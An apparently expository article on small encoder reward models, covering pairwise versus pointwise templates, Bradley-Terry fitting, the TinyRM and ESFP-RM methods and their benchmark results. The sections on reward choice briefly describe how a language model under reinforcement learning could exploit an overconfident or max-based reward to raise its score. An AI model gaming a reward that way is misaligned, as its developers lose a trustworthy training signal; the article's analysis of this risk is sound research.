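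Pointwise templates avoid bias from the order of the responses, because each template contains only one. The model may still lean towards "Yes" in general, but if this adds the same amount to every response's log-odds, the ranking stays the same.

### The cost of choosing the best of N

Best-of-N sampling with a pointwise template takes $N$ readings, one for each response. Comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$ readings, and repeating each comparison with the two responses swapped doubles this to $N(N-1)$. For 16 responses, these counts are 16, 120 and 240.

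Pairwise readings are also longer. With a prompt of 200 tokens and responses of 500 tokens each, the 16 pointwise readings contain about 11,200 tokens and the 240 pairwise readings contain 288,000, about 26 times as many. Using a small model offsets some of this, because computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A 400-million-parameter model would need about a seventh as much computation for all 240 comparisons as a 70-billion-parameter model would need for 16 pointwise scores.

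A knockout tournament needs only $N - 1$ comparisons, so 16 responses require 15, or 30 with swapping. But one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response.

### Cyclic preferences and Bradley-Terry scores

Even without such errors, the winner of a knockout can depend on the draw. A pairwise model judges each pair separately, so its preferences can form a cycle. It might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is more detailed, and C to A because C is more polite. In a knockout between these three, whichever response sits out the opening round wins. Pointwise scores can't form such a cycle, because numbers have an order.

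A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the comparisons to give each response $i$ one score $s_i$. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains, the usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Since a masked model provides probabilities, the fit can use these instead of bare wins and losses. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes such a "soft" fit for chatbot judges and removes position bias first, because otherwise the probabilities from the two orders need not be consistent. With $p_{ij}$ for the corrected probability that $i$ beats $j$, the fit minimises

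$$L = -\sum_{i<j} \Big[\, p_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1 - p_{ij}) \log \sigma(s_j - s_i) \Big].$$

Suppose the corrected log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C, and 0.2 for C over A. These preferences form a cycle, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.73 and 0.55. Only differences between scores matter, so the developer can require the scores to add up to zero. The best fit is then about 0.07 for A, 0.18 for B and −0.24 for C. B scores highest, even though A was preferred to B, because the preference for B over C was the strongest of the three. The fitted scores give A a probability of only 0.47 against B, while the model gave 0.60. Large gaps of this kind suggest that no single set of scores describes the preferences well.

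Hard verdicts also cause a problem when one response wins every comparison, because raising its score always improves the fit and so no finite score is best. Cai and colleagues mention this as a known limit of the method. Probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 avoid the problem, as long as the comparisons link all the responses.

The fit can also estimate position bias, and Cai and colleagues show that it doesn't always need both orders of a pair. Let A be choice 0 against B, B against C, and C against A. Each log-odds for choice 0 is then a difference of scores plus $b$:

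$$(s_A - s_B + b) + (s_B - s_C + b) + (s_C - s_A + b) = 3b.$$

This design needs only half as many readings as swapping every pair, but it can't distinguish position bias from a genuine cycle. If the readings were 0.4, 1.0 and 0.2, as in the example above, the fit would give a bias of 0.53 and no cycle. Swapping every pair distinguishes them, as long as the bias is additive.

Accounting for position matters when the bias is large. Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 judgements from four datasets in which chatbots compared language models' answers. One judge chose whichever response came first in more than 99% of swapped comparisons. Adding a position term to the Bradley-Terry fit reduced prediction loss on held-out judgements by 14 to 23%. On one dataset, it also changed the top-ranked model from claude-v1 to GPT-4, in agreement with human votes. But those fits combine judgements across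 many prompts, whereas best-of-N sampling must rank the responses to one prompt from far fewer comparisons.

### Probability or log-odds as the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each sampled response. A pointwise template provides it directly. With a pairwise template, the developer can compare every sample with a fixed reference response, or compare the samples with one another and fit Bradley-Terry scores. Ning and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt during training, so comparing every pair would again take 120 readings per prompt, or 240 with swapping. The fitted scores would also be relative, so they would stay the same if all 16 responses improved equally.

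Ning and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" as the reward $R$. (In their full method, it is the higher of two probabilities, each based on a different explanation.) Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $y$ is a sampled response, $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_0$ is the same model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

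The reward could be the log-odds of "Yes" instead of its probability. In best-of-N sampling, this makes no difference unless rounding creates ties, because both scales rank the responses in the same order. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 both round to 1. In reinforcement learning, the distances between rewards matter too. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998 differ by only 0.018, but their log-odds are 3.9 and 6.2, a difference of about 2.3.

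The ideal solution to the training objective multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. With log-odds as the reward and $\beta = 1$, this factor is proportional to the odds, which are 49 to 1 for the response at 0.98 and 499 to 1 for the one at 0.998. Training would therefore favour the response at 0.998 over the one at 0.98 by an additional factor of about ten. With probability as the reward, the additional factor would be $e^{0.018}$, or about 1.02.

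A developer could make up for the difference in scale by changing $\beta$, but the two rewards also rank improvements differently. Raising a response's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.10 to the probability and 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.998 adds only 0.018 to the probability but 2.32 to the log-odds.

The main argument for using probability as the reward is that it limits the damage from an overconfident reward model. Among 1,000 responses correctly scored 0.998, only about two would be bad, so a developer would need thousands of labelled examples to check whether such scores are accurate. A reward based on log-odds puts great weight on differences between scores this close to 1, and because it has no upper limit, the language model can keep gaining by exploiting whatever raises the score. A reward based on probability can rise by at most 0.02 once the score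 reaches 0.98, so the model has little more to gain.

That flatness is also a reason not to use probability as the reward. Once most samples score above 0.98, the reward hardly distinguishes them, and the penalty can outweigh the gain from any further improvement. At the bottom of the scale, a poor model gains almost nothing by moving from 0.002 to 0.02, although its odds have grown tenfold. Log-odds still distinguish samples at both ends. They also match the usual reward models, whose Bradley-Terry scores are on a log-odds scale.

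The logarithm of the probability is a compromise. It separates 0.002 from 0.02 by 2.3, about as much as log-odds do, but 0.98 from 0.998 by only 0.018. It therefore rewards the language model for fixing bad responses but adds little reward for pushing high scores to the extreme. Another option is to cap the log-odds.

The choice between probability and log-odds matters far more for a reward model that gives nearly every response a score close to 0 or 1 than for one with moderate scores. Ning and colleagues report two example scores from their model, 0.32 and 0.84. In that range, probability and log-odds are close to proportional, so either should work about equally well.

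### Fitting two responses into the input

In an encoder with a limit of 512 tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens and a template of 30 would leave 382 tokens for one response in the pointwise format, or 191 for each of two responses in the pairwise format. With ModernBERT's limit of 8,192 tokens, the same prompt and a pairwise template of the same length would leave about 4,000 tokens per response, which is enough for most answers but not for long documents or programs. Earlier turns of a conversation and any written explanation also count towards the limit in both formats.

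If the text is too long, the developer has to decide what to cut. Cutting off the end would remove the masked token and part of choice 1. Keeping the question and shortening only choice 1 would be little better, because swapping the responses would change which one is incomplete. The two readings would then compare different texts, and the correction for position bias would not be valid. It is safer to cut each response to the same maximum length before filling in the template, so that both orders contain the same text. This may still remove the decisive mistake, but a pointwise template is less likely to lose it because it has room for a response twice as long.

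## Training on preference pairs: the TinyRM recipe

TinyRM, which Pan presented at a workshop in July 2025, is a family of seven reward models that compare two responses by filling in a masked token. Six are specialists, with a small and a large model for each of chat, reasoning and safety. The small ones are built on ModernBERT-Base (150 million parameters) and the large ones on ModernBERT-Large (400 million). The seventh, also built on ModernBERT-Large, covers all three domains. Pan started from the plain encoders rather than the instruction-trained version that Clavié and colleagues had built, so the models had to learn the question format from the preference pairs.

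### The training signal

The recipe uses the pairwise template with the digits 0 and 1. One of Pan's examples opens with "Determine the best choice based on mathematical or programmatic accuracy." The two choices are answers with Python code that converts a time from AM/PM to 24-hour format, and a separator token goes between them.

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the correct label word's probability, also called the cross-entropy. In ordinary mask filling, the probability of the correct digit $l$ comes from a softmax over the whole vocabulary. The loss then has two parts:

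$$-\log P(l) = -\log \frac{P(l)}{P(0) + P(1)} \;-\; \log\big(P(0) + P(1)\big).$$

The first part of the loss depends on how the model ranks the two responses, and the second depends only on how much probability it gives to words that aren't verdicts. In the South African example, the model gave "1" a probability of 0.69 and "0" a probability of 0.09, so the loss is about 0.37, with roughly two thirds coming from the second part. Any pair can teach the model that a digit belongs in the gap, whichever response is better, so the second part should shrink quickly, leaving mainly the ranking to learn.

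Before settling on the template, Pan tried two other ways to turn the encoder into a reward model. One put a new classification head on either the hidden state of a special summary token or the average hidden state over all positions. The other labeled every token by whether it came from a chosen or a rejected response, in the hope that the model would learn more from many labels than from one. Pan reports that the template did significantly better than both, but gives no numbers.

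The failure of token labels is unsurprising, because when two programs differ by a single wrong operator, almost every token appears in both, once with each label. The classification head's poor result is more surprising, because Clavié and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of head on ordinary classification tasks with plenty of data. Preference pairs may be different, perhaps because the template states the criterion. But Pan tried the heads in early experiments and doesn't say how thoroughly they were tuned, or whether their input included one response or both.

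### The preference data

Every model trained for one epoch, a single pass through its data, with a batch size of 256. If the batch size counts pairs, the number of weight updates is about the number of pairs in the dataset divided by 256.

| Model | Training data | Pairs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | HH-RLHF (161,000), WebGPT Comparisons (14,300), Skywork Chat (7,220) | 182,500 | 713 |
| Reasoning | Skywork Reasoning | 54,600 | 213 |
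| Safety | PKU-SafeRLHF (26,900), Skywork Safety (15,200) | 42,100 | 164 |
| All domains | All of the above | 279,200 | 1,091 |

These training runs are short, and longer ones might have helped. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models of the usual kind to study choices like this. They list the best model for each of eighteen combinations of base model and data. Eight of those models had trained for two epochs, although the standard advice is to stop after one.

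HH-RLHF makes up 88% of the chat data. It is one of the older collections for which Lambert and colleagues give the accuracy ceiling of 60 to 70%, so the chat specialist learned mostly from noisy labels. All of the reasoning pairs come from Skywork, which Malik and colleagues describe as selected from existing datasets to get very high scores on existing benchmarks. Pan used a decontaminated version with the known test overlap removed, but the remaining pairs can still resemble the test in style and subject.

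### DoRA and layer freezing

Pan used two techniques that limit how far training can change the encoder. DoRA, short for weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, extends an older technique called LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of a weight matrix. LoRA leaves the pretrained matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. A small rank $r$ leaves few weights to train. The product $BA$ is zero at the start, so training begins from the unchanged model (*Dual Decomposition of Weights and Singular Value Low Rank Adaptation*, 2025).

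DoRA treats the length of each column separately from its direction. *BiDoRA* (2024) gives the reason: LoRA and full fine-tuning change lengths and directions in different patterns, and DoRA tries to remove that discrepancy. Each column $j$ of the new matrix is

$$w'_j = m_j \, \frac{w_j + \Delta_j}{\lVert w_j + \Delta_j \rVert},$$

where $w_j$ is the pretrained column, $\Delta_j$ is the matching column of $BA$, and $m_j$ is a trainable length. Suppose that a column is (3, 4), with length 5, and the correction is (5, 2). The sum is (8, 6), with length 10. Dividing by 10 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6), and multiplying by the old length gives (4, 3). The correction has turned the column without stretching it. To make the column longer, training has to raise $m_j$.

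*ChainDoRA* (2026) points out that DoRA adds no work when the model is in use, because a developer can compute $W'$ once after training and discard the separate parts. DoRA does add work during training. In *Scaling DoRA*, Zelenin and Zhuravlyova (2026) calculate that computing the column lengths of one large matrix can take about 512 megabytes of temporary memory. This hardly matters for a small encoder, where a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns takes about 2 megabytes in a 16-bit format. Training can also become unstable, because the gradients can explode if the length in the denominator becomes very small, according to *DoRAN* (2025).

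Freezing is a simpler method in which the developer keeps the weights of the lower layers fixed and trains only the upper ones. Pan's reason for freezing the lower layers is that they hold general knowledge of language, which a few hundred updates on preference pairs could damage.

Pan chose the settings with a Bayesian search, which uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. It varied the learning rate, the number of frozen layers, the use and rank of DoRA, and the instruction prefix. The best runs used DoRA only for reasoning, with a rank of 128. The other settings vary without an obvious pattern. (ModernBERT-Large has 28 layers and ModernBERT-Base has 22.)

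| Domain | Frozen layers, large | Frozen layers, base | Learning rate, large | Learning rate, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 26 | 2 | 0.000079 | 0.000076 |
| Reasoning | 12 | 17 | 0.000023 | 0.000084 |
| Safety | 7 | 12 | 0.000058 | 0.000015 |
| All domains | 5 | – | 0.000094 | – |

For chat, the best large model froze all but two layers, while the best base model froze only two. If freezing had a strong and consistent effect, the best settings for the two sizes would probably be more similar. It seems more likely that many settings work about equally well and that the search picked among them partly by chance.

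Pan says that DoRA gave significant gains over full fine-tuning on reasoning, again without numbers, and takes this as a sign that the encoder already has reasoning ability that light training can bring out. This is possible, but a rank of 128 isn't especially light. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, it leaves about 263,000 trainable weights, a quarter of the full number. In *EDoRA* (2025), DoRA's average on six language tasks stayed between 83.3 and 83.8 for every rank from 4 to 25, so ranks far below 128 are often enough for classification. DoRA could also have helped by keeping the model from overfitting to the 54,600 pairs.

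### Results on RewardBench

Pan tested the models on RewardBench and compared them with models on its public leaderboard. The overall score is the plain average of the three domains.

| Model | Overall | Reasoning | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 91.0 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
| TinyRM specialists, 400M | 86.4 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 78.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 86.4 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 93.0 |
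| TinyRM specialists, 150M | 78.4 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 73.5 |
| TinyRM for all domains, 400M | 75.6 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 71.0 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, 400M | 64.9 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 82.8 |

The large specialist is effectively tied with the 70B model on reasoning, although the 70B model is 175 times its size. The specialist leads by 0.6 points, which is only about nine of the 1,431 pairs. It makes about one and a half times as many mistakes as the 70B model on safety, and about twice as many on chat.

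Pan suspects that chat is hard for TinyRM because the large models had already learned to hold conversations before they became reward models. To test this, Pan fine-tuned on one epoch of conversations from the OpenAssistant2 dataset, which raised chat accuracy from 78.8% to 83.9%. The gain supports the explanation, though the specialist would still be almost 6 points behind the 70B model. The other possible cause is the shortage of good public preference data for conversation, and the large share of HH-RLHF in the training set is consistent with this.

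Pan's chat column merges two RewardBench sections. Chat has 358 pairs, many with an obvious winner, such as GPT-4 Turbo against an early 7B model. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, including many in which a polished answer responds to a slightly different question. Pan uses a weighted average without giving the weights, but they can't be the numbers of pairs. With those weights, the OpenAssistant model would need at least 69% on Chat Hard to reach 82.8, even with a perfect score on Chat. Lambert and colleagues measured 22.8% for it on Chat Hard in 2024. Its safety and reasoning scores differ by less than 5 points between the two sources, so such a large difference on Chat Hard is unlikely. The merged column therefore probably gives most of the weight to the easy pairs, and a model that scores 78.8 could do much worse on the hard ones.

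### One model for everything

The specialists' score of 86.4 comes from three models with 1.2 billion parameters in total, each judging only its own part of the benchmark. RewardBench labels each pair with the part it belongs to, but prompts in a chatbot service arrive without such a label, so the developer would need another step to send each one to the right specialist.

The single large model for all domains scored 75.6, almost 11 points lower, and even the 150-million-parameter specialists beat it. It had trained on the same reasoning pairs as the reasoning specialist, yet scored 14.5 points lower on reasoning. This may be because chat pairs made up 65% of its data, or because it didn't use DoRA. A 400-million-parameter model may also be too small to learn three kinds of judgement well. Mixing data doesn't always hurt reward models. Malik and colleagues combined two preference datasets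 and got a higher average than with either alone, for every base model on which they tried both. But their models had at least 7 billion parameters, and they didn't compare against specialists.

Pan also tried to merge the specialists after training by averaging their weights, a method that other researchers had used to make larger reward models more robust. None of the averaged models performed well in all domains. Averaging tends to work when the models' weights stay close during training, and the specialists' weights may have diverged too far because they were trained with different data, learning rates and frozen layers.

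### Seeing both responses

The other reward models in the table scored each response alone, as the official RewardBench procedure requires, while TinyRM received both responses together. Pan acknowledges that this makes the comparison unequal, but argues that developers can use a reward model this way in practice. That argument is fair for anyone who only has to choose between responses. Chatbots acting as judges also receive both responses, so Claude's score is more comparable to TinyRM's than the 70B model's score is.

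Seeing both responses could be a large advantage on reasoning. The code pairs set a correct program against one with a bug, and the two often differ by only a token or two. A model that sees both can compare the two versions where they differ, while a model that scores one program has to detect the bug without that help. Lambert and colleagues tested two reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and their results give a rough estimate of the advantage. The model that compares pairs got 94.7% on reasoning, and the one that scores single responses got 86.4%. On Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, they were within 2 points of each other. The two may also differ in their training, but a gain of around 8 points on reasoning would be more than enough to explain how TinyRM matched the 70B model.

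Putting two responses in the input doesn't guarantee good reasoning, though. PairRM, an older encoder-based model with 400 million parameters, also compares pairs, and it scored 49.0% on reasoning, roughly chance. It would have made a better baseline for TinyRM than the OpenAssistant model, which differs from TinyRM in almost everything except size. The OpenAssistant model scores one response at a time, uses a classification head, and starts from DeBERTaV3. It was also on RewardBench before the Skywork data was released, so it can't have learned from the pairs that make up TinyRM's whole reasoning set. With so many differences, TinyRM's 21-point lead over it in the overall score is very little evidence that the template helps.

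The OpenAssistant model's 38.5% on reasoning is also odd, because it is well below the roughly 50% that a model unable to judge code or mathematics would score. Half of the reasoning score comes from mathematics pairs in which the right answer is a human-written reference solution and the wrong one comes from a language model. A reward model that gives higher scores to the style of language models will get many of these pairs wrong, and one that gives higher scores to the style of the references will get them right without checking the mathematics. Lambert and colleagues warn about such spurious cues in the reasoning section.

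Style can't account for all of TinyRM's success. Mathematics and code have equal weight in the official score, so even if the specialist got every mathematics pair right, it would need about 82% on the code pairs to reach 91.2. Style offers little help when two programs are nearly identical, so the small encoder seems able to tell correct code from buggy code fairly well, at least side by side.

### Which part of the recipe works?

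TinyRM differs from earlier small reward models in its template, pairwise input, Skywork data, DoRA, freezing and search, but Pan ran no ablations, which would remove these components one at a time. A useful first ablation would keep the encoder, the data and both responses in the input, but replace the masked token with a classification head tuned with an equally long search. If the head scored within a point or two of the masked token, as it did for Clavié and colleagues on ordinary classification, most of TinyRM's gain would have to come from something other than the template.

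Pan also doesn't say which data the search used to compare runs. If it was RewardBench, the reported scores are somewhat too high, because the best of many runs usually owes part of its score to luck. For the large safety specialist, with 740 test pairs, chance gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. The best of 20 equally good runs with independent errors would score about 2 points above their average. The effect of luck should be smaller here, since all the runs would share the same test pairs. A search on the benchmark could also favour settings that suit its pairs but wouldn't help elsewhere. Neither effect is likely to explain a 14-point gap, but 2 points would be enough to change whether TinyRM beats the 70B model on reasoning.

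Other researchers avoid the question by setting aside part of the benchmark for development. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses the first 130 examples of each RewardBench category for development and tests on the rest. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) does the same with 100 examples from each of five parts of RewardBench 2.

### RewardBench and its successor

RewardBench was the first public benchmark for reward models. Researchers still report scores on it in 2026, but it has become less informative about strong models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues compared scores on the old and new benchmarks and found a weaker correlation for other developers' models than for their own. They suggest that developers may have tuned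 their models to the old benchmark.

RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, shortly before TinyRM. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are real user requests that hadn't appeared in earlier benchmarks, whereas most of the original RewardBench's prompts came from well-known tests. The new benchmark's six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether an answer addresses the actual question) and ties. In the ties domain, several answers are equally right, as when a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

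Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Leading models score around 20 points lower than on the first version, partly because they must prefer the right response to all three wrong ones. A model that gets 90% of pairs right, with independent errors, would do this only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time. The prompts are also harder. The best model in the paper, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

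Pan reports no results on RewardBench 2. Running TinyRM on it would take at least three comparisons per prompt, because the template fits only two responses. The results would show whether the specialists handle unfamiliar requests. The benchmark would also favor TinyRM less, because it has no code domain, and code makes up half of the reasoning score on which TinyRM does best.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. For best-of-N sampling with 16 responses, the correlation across 113 reward models was 0.87, which is encouraging for Pan's intended use. The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 led to similar results if they came from the same family as the language model being trained. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model, even if it had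 a top score. A ModernBERT reward model never shares a family with the chatbot it trains. Malik and colleagues tested no encoders, so the drop may not carry over to ModernBERT, but it is a reason to try TinyRM in best-of-N selection first.

No independent replication of TinyRM seems to have appeared by late 2026, though encoder reward models are still in use. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) includes the OpenAssistant DeBERTa model among its baselines and reports that adding hand-built features to the text raised pairwise accuracy by roughly 7 to 11% across the architectures tested. It uses the DeBERTa model as a classifier, so its results don't show whether answering with a masked token would have worked better.

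## Adding a written explanation before the verdict: ESFP-RM

A small masked model can't write out its reasons before it fills in the blank. In ESFP-RM (explanation-based slot framework for prediction), Ning and colleagues therefore have a next-token model write short arguments for and against a response, which a masked model reads before answering Yes or No. They released the method in August 2025, a month after TinyRM, and presented it at the AAAI conference in January 2026.

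### Two explanations for every response

The explanations come from OPT, a family of next-token models that Meta released in 2022. For each response, OPT writes one explanation assuming the answer is correct and another assuming it is incorrect. Each explanation is supposed to be 50 to 80 words long and begin with "because:". It has to discuss how the answer is helpful, honest and harmless if the assumed label is "yes", or how it is unhelpful, deceptive and harmful if the label is "no".

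Every response gets both a favourable and an unfavourable explanation, so having a favourable one doesn't indicate that the response is good. One example is the refusal "Sorry, I cannot assist it", from the pair about a picture of a pop singer. In the favourable explanation, the refusal is helpful because it declines an inappropriate request. In the unfavourable one, it is unhelpful because it overlooks the harmless meanings of "hot", and deceptive because it hides the real reason for refusing.

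The masked model reads the prompt, the response, the question "and the answer is correct? [M](Yes/No)?" and one of the explanations. Ning and colleagues list the parts in this order, which puts the explanation after the blank. A masked model can still use it there, but a next-token model could use it only if it came before the blank.

The masked model makes two passes, one with each explanation, and the reward is the larger probability of "Yes". With $p$ for the prompt, $r$ for the response, $w$ for the question, and $e_{\text{Yes}}$ and $e_{\text{No}}$ for the explanations, the reward is

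$$R(p, r) = \max\big\{ P(\text{Yes} \mid p, r, w, e_{\text{Yes}}),\; P(\text{Yes} \mid p, r, w, e_{\text{No}}) \big\}.$$

Fine-tuning the masked model is optional. It uses preference pairs, split as before into a preferred response $r^+$ with the label "Yes" and a rejected response $r^-$ with the label "No". The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\sum_{y \in \{\text{Yes}, \text{No}\}} \Big[ \log P(\text{Yes} \mid p, r^+, w, e^+_y) + \log P(\text{No} \mid p, r^-, w, e^-_y) \Big],$$

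where $e^+_y$ and $e^-_y$ are the explanations that OPT wrote for each response under the assumed label $y$. The right answer stays the same whichever explanation is in the input. Favourable explanations therefore appear equally often with "Yes" and with "No", and the model can't lower the loss by simply agreeing with whatever it reads.

### What the maximum leaves out

Suppose that a good response gets a Yes-probability of 0.80 with the favourable explanation and 0.45 with the unfavourable one, while a bad response gets 0.70 and 0.10. Taking the maximum gives rewards of 0.80 and 0.70, a margin of 0.10. Taking the mean would give 0.625 and 0.40, a margin of 0.225. The responses differ most with the unfavourable explanation (0.45 against 0.10), and the maximum leaves out those probabilities.

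Using the maximum instead of the mean can also change how responses rank. A response with readings of 0.65 and 0.60 would score below the bad response under the maximum but well above it under the mean. If the maximum were used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the language model could raise its reward by writing answers that are easy to defend, even if they are just as easy to criticise.

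One argument for the maximum is that OPT has to criticise even excellent answers, so its objections can be far-fetched. If the unfavourable readings are mostly noise, leaving them out should help. But then the developer could skip the unfavourable explanations, which in the example would halve the work without changing either reward. Skipping them would change a reward only if a response got a higher Yes-probability with the criticism than with the praise, and that seems a poor reason to reward it more.

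The training loss also treats the readings differently from the reward. For the four readings in the example, it is

$$-\log 0.80 - \log 0.45 - \log 0.30 - \log 0.90 \approx 2.33,$$

and just over half of this comes from the bad response with its favourable explanation. Fine-tuning thus works on all four readings, although the reward uses only one per response. The mean would match the training better.

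A favourable explanation does not guarantee a high reward. In one published example, the response gives careful safety advice to an adult looking for a partner in the BDSM community. OPT generated a long, favourable explanation, but ESFP-RM gave the response only 0.32. In another example, the response refuses a sexual request involving a minor, and ESFP-RM gave it 0.84. A conventional reward model gave the safety advice 0.67 and the refusal 0.43. ESFP-RM's score for the refusal looks like an improvement, but its low score for the safety advice is hard to justify.

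### Accuracy on unfamiliar preference data

Ning and colleagues tested the method on two preference datasets outside the reward models' training data. The RMB benchmark covers 49 real-world scenarios and has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. SHP contains people's preferences between answers to questions in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice.

| Reward model | Starting model | RMB helpful | RMB harmless | SHP | Average |
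|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.63 | 66.11 | 52.14 | 57.63 |
| Bradley-Terry | Qwen2.5 7B | 55.37 | 67.03 | 53.56 | 58.65 |
| Pairwise | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.84 | 65.78 | 53.56 | 58.06 |
| Pairwise | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.21 | 64.29 | 51.98 | 56.83 |
| Generative | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.08 | 64.38 | 51.92 | 56.46 |
| Generative | Qwen2.5 7B | 51.21 | 65.21 | 52.12 | 56.18 |
| Generative with explanation | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.19 | 68.25 | 51.47 | 57.97 |
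| Generative with explanation | Qwen2.5 7B | 52.93 | 67.11 | 52.22 | 57.42 |
| Plain masked | BERT-large | 45.79 | 55.09 | 50.77 | 50.55 |
| Plain masked | DeBERTa-large | 52.56 | 60.12 | 50.87 | 54.52 |
| ESFP-RM | BERT-large | 59.07 | 68.11 | 53.86 | 60.35 |
| ESFP-RM | DeBERTa-large | 61.42 | 69.12 | 52.77 | **61.10** |

The explanations raised the average by 9.8 points for BERT-large and 6.6 for DeBERTa-large. The generative models, which are next-token models acting as judges, gained only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Both versions of ESFP-RM had higher averages than every other model in the table, even though the masked models are about a twentieth the size of the Llama and Qwen models.

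ESFP-RM's lead comes mostly from the helpfulness part of RMB, where the DeBERTa version is 6 points ahead of the best competitor. On harmlessness it leads by only 0.9 points, and the BERT version is slightly behind the Llama model with explanations. On SHP, all twelve models scored between 50.8% and 53.9%, and the DeBERTa version did worse than two of the conventional models. The SHP scores are too close to guessing to be of much use in choosing between the designs.

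Ning and colleagues conclude that training on preference pairs generalises less well than their method. The results are consistent with this, but the best conventional model is only 2.5 points behind on average. An accuracy of 61% is also low for a model meant to replace human judgements.

### Win rates after reinforcement learning

Ning and colleagues also used each reward model to train a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. The tasks were helpful conversation, harmless conversation and summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

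The trained chatbot then answered test prompts alongside one of two opponents. The SFT opponent had learned only from example answers. The PPO opponent had also been trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a Bradley-Terry reward model. GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The win rate is the share of non-tied comparisons that the trained chatbot won.

Against the PPO opponent, a chatbot trained with ESFP-RM won 61.11% of the decided comparisons on helpfulness, 61.22% on harmlessness and 70.41% on TL;DR. Ning and colleagues had not fine-tuned the masked model for these runs, so a reward model with no training on preference pairs did better than one trained on them. But another reward model in the same comparison did better than ESFP-RM on TL;DR, with 73.08%.

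Against the SFT opponent on harmlessness, ESFP-RM with BERT-large reached 79.66%. The generative reward model based on Qwen2.5 7B reached 68.67% without explanations and 74.63% with them.

Each of these win rates probably comes from fewer than 100 decided comparisons. All seven match fractions with a denominator below 100, and the chance of this would be about 1 in 5,000 if the tests had been much larger. For example, 70.41% matches 69 wins in 98 comparisons, 61.22% matches 60 in 98, and 79.66% matches 47 in 59.

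With so few comparisons, a win rate of 61% has a 95% confidence interval at least as wide as 51% to 71%. ESFP-RM's lead over the PPO opponent on helpfulness and harmlessness is therefore only just distinguishable from chance. Its deficit of 2.7 points on TL;DR has a standard error of at least 6 points, so it doesn't show that the other reward model is better. Likewise, the 5-point lead over the generative model with explanations doesn't show that ESFP-RM is better.

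Leaving out ties can also make a lead look larger than it is. If the harmlessness test had 100 prompts, for example, 47 wins and 12 losses would mean GPT-4o found no difference on the other 41.

Fine-tuning the masked model on 1,000 batches of 64 examples added relatively little on all three tasks. Ning and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is helpful but not necessary.

### The argument from natural language inference

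Ning and colleagues derive their method from natural language inference, the sentence-pair task in SNLI and MNLI. An inference model takes a premise and a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it, and produces a score. A pointwise reward model does the same with a prompt and a response. Ning and colleagues therefore treat reward modelling as a form of natural language inference, and expect a model that understands language better to be a better reward model.

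The shared form only weakly supports this, because a model that rates translations or search results also scores two texts. The tasks differ in what a correct score depends on. A reader can infer that a woman is happy from the premise that she has "a very big grin". The question about the South African president does not contain its answer, so a judge has to know it already. Many preferences also depend on taste, as Ning and colleagues acknowledge when they contrast objective logical consistency with subjective human preference.

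They also compared the two tasks on 800 examples from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with written explanations. The model chose between "entailment" and "contradiction" in one version and answered the Yes/No question from ESFP-RM's template in the other. They report a strong correlation between inference and reward modelling. But both versions of their published example use the same two sentences about the woman with the grin. A correlation between such versions shows that a model responds similarly to two wordings of one question, but not that a model that is good at inference can predict which answer people prefer.

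The accuracy gain on e-SNLI looks like much stronger evidence. The two masked models scored 51.78% and 59.78% without explanations, and 90.23% and 92.33% with them. Ning and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations extend what a masked model can understand, and they built ESFP-RM on that finding.

### A baseline without training

The scores without explanations are far too low for models that have learned the task. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained an older kind of network on the same sentence pairs and got 84.01% without using explanations as input. They also cite a model that reached 67% from the hypothesis alone, because certain words are common under certain labels ("nobody" and "sleeping" often appear in contradictions). Both models chose among three labels, while the examples from Ning and colleagues have only two, which should make the task easier.

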